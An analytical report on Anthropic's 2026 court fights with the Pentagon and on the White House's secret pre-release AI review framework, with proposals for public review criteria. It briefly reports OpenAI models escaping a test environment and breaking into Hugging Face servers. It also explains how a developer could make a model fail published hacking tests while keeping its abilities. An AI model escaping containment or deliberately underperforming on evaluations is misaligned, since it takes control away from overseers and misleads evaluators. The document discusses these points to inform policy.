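Officials had also behaved as though they wanted Anthropic's help. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the military needed Claude. The day after the formal finding, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Later the government discussed using Mythos for sensitive work. These actions are strong evidence that officials did not expect sabotage. They are weaker evidence about whether officials had a milder worry, that Claude might refuse a task the military needed done, because the Pentagon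 could have had that worry and still wanted Claude badly.

### Lin's test for retaliation

Under the test Lin applied, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that officials did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for what they did. If it succeeds, officials must prove that they would have done the same thing anyway, not just that they could have.

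The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been arguing publicly about how the government should use AI. The government did not dispute that its penalties would deter a company from speaking. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue because of the penalties, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

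Lin relied on the timing, the two posts and Michael's memo as evidence of motive. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Michael had written that the company became a greater risk when it began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials rarely state such a motive in the document meant to justify their decision.

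The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. She also reasoned that if Anthropic might secretly sabotage its model whatever contract it signed, signing would not have removed the risk, so the refusal to sign could not explain the penalty.

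This is a good argument that the security rationale was a pretext, but a weaker one that speech was the real motive. Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February, before Amodei's public refusal, that it could avoid the designation by agreeing to his terms. The refusal itself may therefore have mattered a great deal to him, whatever his lawyers argued later. But the breadth of the penalties is harder to explain by the refusal. The Pentagon did not need to stop housing regulators from using Claude, or forbid a defence contractor to use it for unrelated private business, to get the contract it wanted.

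Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates. Lin held that the penalties went too far beyond ending a contract for this more lenient test to apply, and that they would fail it anyway. At the hearing, she asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

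### Notice, statute and reasons

Lin also found that Anthropic had a constitutional right to a hearing before the penalties took effect. Damage to a company's reputation creates that right only if officials also take away a legal status, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Officials can act before a hearing in an emergency, but the Pentagon had not shown one. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. That court held that officials should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing.

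A reply might have made a difference in Anthropic's case. The memo's main claim was wrong about how the technology works, and Anthropic could have corrected it in a page. But Anthropic learned the basis for the section 3252 finding only after suing. In the parallel case, Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received the 3 March determination on 19 March.

The designation also failed under the statute. Lin read section 3252's definition of risk, which refers to an "adversary", as aimed at covert acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. She reasoned that the statute would put no real limit on the secretary if a supplier became a potential adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions.

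Hegseth had also skipped steps. He asserted in a standard phrase that no milder measure would work, as the statute requires, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered an alternative, and his letters to Congress did not discuss any. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. Although Congress had removed that requirement from the statute in 2024, the department had kept it in its own rules, and Lin held the department to them.

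Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary and capricious. Michael had produced the memo one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion, and the government's reasons had kept changing. Judges usually defer to officials' predictions about security, but the Supreme Court held in a 2019 census case that judges need not accept a contrived reason. Lin could apply that rule by comparing what officials wrote with what they knew and did, without judging how dangerous Claude was.

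### What Anthropic lost, and what Lin ordered

Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had cited procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that he lacked the authority. Anthropic also claimed that agencies had issued unauthorised orders. Lin rejected this claim for five of them, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because they had begun to drop Claude but the record did not show a final decision. Four more defendants, including the Federal Reserve, had taken no part.

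She cancelled the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on private dealings, which the government had already conceded he had no authority to impose. She also approved a permanent injunction, partly because cancelling those two measures would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's directive. The Pentagon can still stop buying Claude by lawful means, so a court can remove a punishment without restoring the company's sales to the government.

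In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, Clay Calvert (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, faulted officials for making flimsy security allegations and for attacking companies on social media. A less scrupulous official could instead learn to keep quiet, because much of Anthropic's evidence of motive came from what Trump, Hegseth and Michael chose to write down.

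### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the other case, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered Anthropic's challenge, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust might be enough to justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

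Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion on 25 September over the dissent of Karen LeCraft Henderson. Section 4713 defines risk to include the chance that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task. He accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

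The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears. Anthropic had refused the contract term and could change Claude's safeguards and weights. One of its executives had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding. In the California case, neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the penalties that he did not object to that use.

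Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. Katsas answered that the military would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic would shape each one. Unlike the concern that had failed in California, his did not depend on Anthropic hiding anything, because refusals built in openly were enough to raise it. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes him as saying that Anthropic by its own admission "encodes restrictions into Claude". Lin had stressed that the two disputed restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on Pentagon systems. Both descriptions can be true, since a model may refuse some tasks because of its training even if the company cannot enforce the contract.

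On the speech claim, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but saw no link between the two. Its reasoning, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and the Pentagon had still awarded it a large contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when the negotiations failed. Katsas thought that Hegseth's insults were a poor basis for judging whether his action was lawful, and that, apart from the insults, his post was about the contract.

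That timeline shows that the Pentagon was willing to tolerate Anthropic's general views on AI. It is less helpful for determining whether the Pentagon was reacting to the contract refusal or to Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon, because Amodei delivered both in the same public statement, a day before Hegseth acted. The passage about the press in Michael's memo is hard to reconcile with the majority's conclusion. But the contract refusal explains an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain much better than it explains a government-wide ban, and the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the supply chain exclusion.

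The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent its materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and on 3 June Hegseth had declined to change his mind. The majority concluded that the error was harmless because an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. But an official who has publicly called his decision final, as Hegseth had, is unlikely to reverse it when the company replies. Under the majority's reasoning, his refusal then becomes evidence that the company lost nothing by not being heard first.

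Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it in the statute, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She argued that in this context it means something deceptive or subversive, and does not cover a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. She did not reach the speech claim because she thought the statute settled the case.

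Her reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about supply-chain tampering, while the majority's is closer to the literal meaning of one word. The majority's reading also addresses a real problem for the Pentagon, which cannot keep Claude out of its contractors' work simply by not buying it. But almost every AI developer trains its models to refuse something, so under the majority's reading a secretary could probably find the same risk in most models and choose which to exclude.

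### Why the courts disagreed

| Issue | Lin, on section 3252 and the two posts | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Bad motive | Needed | Not needed |
| Milder measures | No sign that anyone considered them | A clean break was reasonable |
| Cause of the penalty | Largely Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
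| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Harmless, and justified by the need for speed |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Exclusion upheld |

The difference between the statutes explains the first two rows. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, and a company can meet one definition but not the other.

Both statutes require officials to consider milder measures, and the same Constitution applies in both courts, so neither explains the rest of the difference between the rulings. The courts were partly judging different acts, since only Lin had the sweeping social media orders before her. They also assigned the burden of proof differently. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted without the speech, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether Anthropic had proved that the speech caused its exclusion. This difference matters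 when the evidence points both ways, because the side with the burden of proof then tends to lose.

### Where the cases stand

Both rulings were in effect in autumn 2026. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and the related agency actions, while the Pentagon can use section 4713 to keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. The Pentagon had set a deadline of 30 September to finish removing Anthropic's products. Contractors can still use Claude in unrelated business, and other federal agencies can buy it.

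On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also accused the majority of ignoring direct evidence of retaliation and departing from the circuit's own due process decisions (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

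The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the disagreement with Lin and the breadth of the majority's definition give the judges reasons to rehear the case. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March preliminary injunction, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

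### Three earlier cases

The Anthropic rulings may not survive in their present form, so older cases are a steadier guide to some of the same questions.

In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that before officials take a company's property on security grounds, they must give it notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews such purchases, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had not seen the evidence. The law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges held that they could still hear a claim that the procedure was unfair. Ralls had no right to the classified evidence, and the court did not cancel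 the order. Ralls settled with the government in 2015.

In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), a judge rejected a security finding because its reasoning was poor. That January the Pentagon had listed Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, as a Communist Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Its evidence was mainly an award that Xiaomi's founder had received from a Chinese ministry and the company's investments in 5G and AI. Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing in March, days before the investment ban was due to take effect. He found that the Pentagon had probably acted arbitrarily and without substantial evidence, since many consumer electronics companies invest in the same technologies. Two months later, the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

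The third case, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), concerned pressure on a company's business partners. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their regulatory power to coerce others into punishing its speech. The ruling let the lawsuit continue, but in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

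*Vullo* could help an AI company that has no formal decision to challenge. Suppose an official hints to cloud providers that they will face trouble for hosting the company's model. The company could sue over the threat if a provider were willing to testify, but many would be unwilling because they would still depend on the official's goodwill.

### What a company could prove after an adverse test

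Suppose the NSA finds that a model has passed the agency's secret threshold, and officials restrict it. A rival's model, which the developer believes is equally capable, stays on sale. The developer has publicly criticised the administration and suspects revenge.

The developer's retaliation claim would be harder to win than Anthropic's. Officials could point to the test result and argue that they would have restricted any model with that score. The Pentagon had no comparable evidence in Lin's court. Lin also had to explain why her case differed from a 2026 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, about an order affecting federal employees' unions. In that case, hostile remarks in a set of talking points did not prove retaliation, because the order itself had a legitimate security basis. A genuine test result would make the developer's case more like the union case, even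 if the officials who acted on the result welcomed it.

The developer's best answer would be evidence that officials knew the rival's model had passed the same threshold and took no action against it, because the score then could not fully explain their decision. A developer bringing a constitutional claim can often demand internal documents beyond the official record. But the rival's results may be classified, and the government can ask a judge to exclude them from the case as state secrets. Officials may also never have tested the rival, in which case there would be no score to compare.

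A developer's statutory claim would depend on which power officials used. Under section 3252, the developer could argue, as Anthropic did, that nobody had found an adversary tampering with anything. Under section 4713, according to Mondaq's account of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, ordinary safety guardrails can count as manipulation if they risk denying the government a function. A developer that responded to a poor test result by making its model refuse more requests could therefore give the Pentagon a stronger reason to exclude it.

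If officials used an export-control letter, the developer could not rely on the most useful part of Lin's ruling, her review of the Pentagon's reasons. Lin learned a lot about those reasons from dates, changing explanations and missing paperwork. In an export-control case, the developer could use such evidence only to support a claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute.

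Judicial deference would probably protect a slanted test better than it protected Michael's memo. Lin could see that a hostile press interview does not make a company a saboteur, and Contreras that an award to a founder does not make a phone company part of an army. A judge is much less likely to notice that testers gave one model 50 attempts and another 10, or to feel qualified to decide which number was correct. The developer would need an expert to explain the problem, and the expert would need to see the test protocol.

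Secret evidence could prevent a developer from correcting the government's mistakes. Under *Ralls* and *Hesai*, a developer can expect to see the unclassified evidence, but if the benchmark is classified, that might be only a one-sentence statement that its model had passed the threshold. Anthropic could correct Michael's mistake because the Pentagon filed its entire record in public. If he had classified the memo, the judge might have been the only one to see the claim about disabling Claude, with no one present who knew it was wrong.

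Officials could also try to prevent judicial review by restricting disclosure under section 3252. Lawfare suggests reading that statute's bar on review narrowly, so that it protects only the decision to keep information secret and companies can still challenge the designation itself. Lin did not discuss the bar, so it remains unclear whether a company whose file is secret could bring that challenge.

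The right to a hearing is the most promising claim in one respect, because the developer does not have to prove anyone's motive. But a dangerous model is a better reason to act quickly than a contract dispute, so judges may accept a hearing held after the government acts. The usual remedy is also limited. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for a proper procedure but left the label in place in the meantime.

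### Why a company may settle first

Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction unusually fast, 17 days after it sued and 27 days after Hegseth's post. If Anthropic had challenged the June export-control order and won on the same timetable, Fable 5 could have returned on 9 July. The company negotiated instead and got it back on 1 July.

A lawsuit might also have failed. In spring 2026, one court granted Anthropic emergency relief and another refused it on much the same facts. Suppose a company thinks it has a 60% chance of an injunction after 27 days, and that otherwise its model will stay offline for 200 days, the time the D.C. Circuit took to rule after Anthropic sued. The expected delay is 0.6 × 27 + 0.4 × 200, or about 96 days. If the company can settle in 19 days, as Anthropic did in June, it should settle unless the government's terms would cost it more than 77 days of sales. This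 calculation favors litigation, because it assumes that the company eventually wins.

This calculation leaves out some reasons to sue. A company can keep talking to officials during its case, as Anthropic did with the White House about Mythos in April, and a strong case may improve the terms of a settlement. Winning would also protect the company the next time officials were angry. But rivals would share that benefit without paying for it, and the company might need the same officials to clear its next model while the case was under way.

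Anthropic's two disputes in 2026 fit this pattern. In March the government wanted Anthropic to abandon restrictions that the company considered part of its reason for existing, and most of its business could carry on while it fought. In June it had lost two models worldwide, and to get them back it had to add a new classifier and promise to cooperate. A company in Anthropic's June position will usually accept such terms, even if it has a good case, and judges will then never examine the finding against it.

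## Public criteria and secret benchmarks

When a company settles, no judge checks whether officials treated it fairly. Members of Congress, journalists and rival companies can still check, but only if they know what rule officials were supposed to follow. A published rule also lets the company predict how officials will treat its next model, and it gives a judge a standard to apply if a later dispute reaches court. Anthropic could hold the Pentagon to the Pentagon's own regulation on risk assessments because the regulation was public.

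All of this is lost when the criteria are secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, is suing to obtain the administration's rules on AI review. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify", and that companies left out of a secret scheme cannot know why. Transformer similarly argued that, without an agreed threshold for danger, it was hard to tell whether the June order against Anthropic came from a worry about safety or was an attempt to crush a company that officials disliked.

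Officials do not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Each part of a testing scheme lets outsiders check something different:

- From the capability that triggers review, such as breaking into a network unaided, a developer can work out whether officials will examine its model.
- From the threshold, outsiders can see whether officials moved the line after learning the scores.
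- From the test tasks, experts can judge whether the test is fair and run it again.
- From the results, anyone can compare one company's model with another's.
- From the reasons for a restriction, the company can work out what it has to fix.
- From the list of trusted partners, competitors can see who got early access.

### What is known of the framework

The order of 2 June classified the benchmarks and the threshold, but not the voluntary framework for giving the government access to models. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official added that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

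Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies are largely relying on memory, according to Axios.

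Outsiders know the contents only through people briefed at those meetings, who told Axios that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that neither of the last two terms is clearly defined. Open models are exempt. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the 30-day review, during which the model sits in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. It was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one.

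Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the test more accurate, because a model can change a lot late in its development. It also gives officials more leverage, since a company with a launch date and waiting customers loses more from a delay.

Five weeks later, Axios reported that companies still did not know who would review their models or how officials would define a covered model. One source paraphrased the government's definition as "you know what I mean". If that is accurate, publishing the text would help less than critics hope. Outsiders could see that the rule was vague but could not use it to show that officials had broken it. A vague rule also leaves companies dependent on good relations with officials. According to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework relies on companies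 that want to be in the government's "good graces".

Companies that were not briefed are worse off. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left out smaller and open-source developers. People in the industry told Semafor that firms without a briefing might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that officials might have good reason to withhold parts of it, but argued that showing the rules only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

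The framework that governs officials' own review is still secret, and the White House did not answer when Semafor asked why. It has been more open about a separate AI accord with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In early December it announced several deadlines that bind the companies, including one for hiring an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

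### The freedom-of-information suit

On 7 August Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury. The group asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal basis. It also asked for the same records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had announced in July. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

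ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. By the end of the month no agency had produced any records, and the group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) asked the court to make the agencies hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. It argued that new models were already going through the review, so a slow answer would come too late to matter.

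In a joint report on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement that month.

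The refusal came on 30 October. ONCD wrote, on behalf of all four agencies, that they had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and that every page was exempt. Protect Democracy posted the letter with an index of the records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
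| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying cleared trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, and officials cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects privileged communications, such as legal advice and discussions before a decision.

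The claim under Exemption 4 looks the strongest. Officials explained that the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists, and a company has good reason to hide its customers from rivals. But that reason would not justify hiding the criteria for choosing among those customers.

The claims about the framework itself are harder to assess. Exemption 1 applies to properly classified information, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) noted in an earlier case, but the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The privilege for discussions before a decision fits the May draft order better than a finished framework, although officials also invoked privileges for presidential communications and legal advice.

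The index alone shows that officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so they were choosing who got early access before they had finished writing the rules. The only record they cited on legal authority was a draft of an executive order, written before Trump signed the final version. The index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms.

News reports up to early December mention no ruling on the exemptions. Even if Protect Democracy wins everything it asked for, the threshold will remain secret.

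### The case for secrecy

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. This is clearly right for the test tasks, because a developer could train its model to fail published tasks while leaving its hacking skills intact. Published answers could also end up in the model's training data by accident and make it look more capable than it is.

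A developer could cheat without any special training if it knew both the tasks and the threshold. Suppose officials restrict any model that solves at least 50 of 100 published tasks, and a developer's model solves 55% of such tasks on average. A single version has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50 by luck. If the developer makes ten slightly different versions, and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one scores below 50 and can be submitted is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. Similar versions tend to fail the same tasks, which would lower this chance, but the developer could raise it by making more versions.

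Publishing test results can also be dangerous. If officials announced that a model could break into a certain kind of industrial control system, attackers would learn which model to use and what to attack, perhaps months before operators had fixed the flaw. Publishing a threshold might reveal which attacks the government thinks it cannot stop.

Companies also have legitimate secrets. The score of an unreleased model shows rivals how much progress its developer has made, and a bad score could hurt a company that is about to sell shares. Protect Democracy noted that two leading developers were reportedly preparing public offerings, but saw this as a reason for disclosure, because investors also need to know the rules. If testing is voluntary, a developer that expects officials to publish its failures may decline to take part.

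Finally, officials who publish a list of dangers may find it hard to act on a danger they left out. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A list written in June might well have omitted this kind of break-in.

But the same incident shows a cost of secrecy. By late August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on what went wrong, and outside evaluators had published their own analysis. As Protect Democracy notes, those evaluators cannot know whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, so they cannot point it out if the review doesn't.

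Together, these arguments justify hiding the tasks, as well as detailed results until someone has fixed the problem. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the broad capabilities that trigger review, the officials who decide, or the criteria for trusted partners. An attacker gains little from knowing that the government reviews models that can break into networks.

### Public triggers and classified tests

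De Mooy proposes publishing the trigger for review while keeping the tests classified. She points out that export rules have worked this way for decades. Officials published the encryption key length or chip performance level at which controls applied, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept the government's assessment methods secret.

The comparison with encryption is helpful but imperfect, because nobody can determine a model's hacking ability from its design the way an engineer can determine the length of an encryption key. Key length is part of a product's design, so the engineer can check it without consulting the government. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try.

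The nearest equivalent is the amount of computing used to train a model, which a developer knows in advance. De Mooy notes that an earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations and that the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. She regards such thresholds as a way to screen models for examination, but a poor measure of danger. If better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with a third of the computing, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only about 0.7 × 10²⁶ and fall below the federal threshold. Later training can also add abilities with little computing. She would therefore combine the screen with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for major changes after training, and a power to update the criteria.

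Companies have exploited public thresholds in export rules. In October 2022 the US restricted advanced chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with each other, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip with data transfer slow enough to be legal. BIS tightened the rule a year later. Nvidia could design around the threshold because it was public, but officials could see how, and the new threshold applied to every chipmaker.

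A public threshold would help most with deciding which companies to test, because officials who reviewed one company's models and ignored a rival's above the same threshold would be visibly breaking the rule.

Officials could probably publish the threshold as well, provided they kept the tasks secret. In the example of the ten versions, the developer succeeds because it can try each one on the real tasks. If officials use 100 fresh tasks, a version that was lucky on the old ones has no advantage, and its chance of scoring below 50 is back to about 13%. However, a public threshold does not fully bind officials if the tasks are secret, because they can make the tasks easier, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

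Published thresholds also matter little if officials can ignore them. Commerce has a public list of controlled items, but Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models by private letter. The Biden administration had planned to add model weights to the list, but BIS rescinded that rule in May 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review.

### What critics want published

De Mooy suggests judging any framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions:

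1. What makes a model covered? She wants officials to publish the kinds of capability, the standard of evidence and the process by which the NSA's director decides, so that a developer can predict a review before it finishes training.
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? Her answer is a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power.
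3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria? She calls the unpublished list of about 100 organisations an industrial policy without accountability.
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? It should get a written explanation, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority.
5. What will the public learn, and when? She asks for prompt notice of any restriction, with its basis, and at least annual figures on the models reviewed, the length of each review and the outcomes.

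She would also require officials who failed to report to notify an inspector general or Congress. Repeated failures could end the scheme unless Congress renewed it.

The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, wants the Commerce Department to adopt a shorter list of public criteria for restricting models already on the market. They would cover the capabilities that trigger review, the notice a company gets, the way to appeal or narrow an order, and a severity threshold that separates a flaw the company can patch from a national security emergency. The Council accepts that some technical details may stay classified.

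That severity threshold is the most useful addition to De Mooy's questions, because Anthropic and the White House disagreed in June about whether the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was an emergency, and neither could point to a rule to settle it. Such a rule would be hard to write, since requiring proof of actual attacks would make officials wait for the harm they were trying to prevent, while including any bypass that might lead to something worse would cover nearly every bypass.

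The reported framework, which the public has not seen, does poorly by either list. It sets a 30-day review period, but people briefed on it described no clear definition of a covered model and no settled criteria for trusted partners.

### An invented case

Suppose the government adopts most of these ideas. It reviews every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and restricts any that solves at least half of a classified set of hacking tasks. It publishes the threshold, the score behind each restriction, the list of trusted partners with the criteria for choosing them, and yearly figures on all reviews. Two companies, Alder and Birch, finish equally capable models. Alder's chief executive has criticised the President, and Birch's is his friend. Officials who wanted to hurt Alder or help Birch could try several things:

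| What officials do | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|
| Review Alder's model and skip Birch's | The missing review, if the yearly figures name each model |
| Lower the threshold to 45% after Alder scores 47% | The change and its date |
| Hold Alder's model for 30 days and Birch's for 10 | The difference, if the figures list each review |
| Give early access to a donor's bank that does not meet the criteria | The bank's name on the list |
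| Make 50 attempts per task on Alder's model and 10 on Birch's | A restriction on Alder that appears to follow the rule |
| Choose tasks that suit Alder's model | The same |
| Ask Alder by phone to delay its release | Nothing |

Publication works well against the first four, but its value depends on how detailed and how prompt it is. If the government reported only that it had reviewed ten models in an average of 12 days, nobody could tell whether each took 12 days or whether nine took 10 and Alder's took 30. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee. The Democrats could object in time if the list of partners were published within days, but not if it were published the following year.

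Publication could make uneven testing look fairer than it was. A model that would miss a 50% threshold with 10 attempts per task can pass it with 50. Officials could restrict Alder's model, publish its score and truthfully state that it had passed a threshold fixed in advance. Outsiders could detect the uneven testing only if officials also published the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget for each model. Those details would help attackers very little, so there is little reason to keep them secret. A biased choice of tasks is harder to detect, because experts would have to see the tasks to notice it.

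There would be no public record of the phone call unless someone disclosed it. Alder could do so, but it will need the same officials to review its next model. The government could require officials to log every request they make to a developer, and an official who broke that rule would at least risk Alder having kept its own record.

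## Notice, evidence, time limits and appeal

Alder could not discover that officials made 50 attempts on its model and only 10 on Birch's unless they had to show it the test record. A fair procedure would give a restricted company that record, time to answer it, a written decision, an end date for the restriction and a right to appeal to a judge. If the company has not released the model yet, officials can take most of these steps before they impose a restriction. If millions of people already use the model, officials may have to restrict it first and hear from the company afterwards.

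### Notice and access to the evidence

A useful notice names the model, the finding, the rule that applies and what the company must do. The letter Anthropic received in June included little of this. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that officials presented their evidence verbally, and calls for written notice so that companies "are not switched off on verbal claims".

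Written notice mainly protects a company against reasons that officials invent later. If they cite a bypass on Friday and foreign spying on Monday, the company can show a judge both documents. Notice won't stop an official who had a respectable pretext from the start, so the company also needs to see the evidence.

To check a finding, the company needs the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the grading rules and the scores of comparable models. It could then repeat the test and see whether testers had tried harder on its model than on others. Officials risk little by describing a bypass to the company whose model it affects, because the company must know about the flaw to repair it. Rivals' results are more sensitive, and although officials could remove the names, there are so few frontier developers that the company would probably guess them.

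When evidence is classified, officials can write an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance read the file. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury had treated an Oregon charity, Al Haramain, unfairly, partly because it had sanctioned the charity on secret evidence without trying either method. The judges still upheld the sanctions, because they thought the Treasury would have reached the same result anyway.

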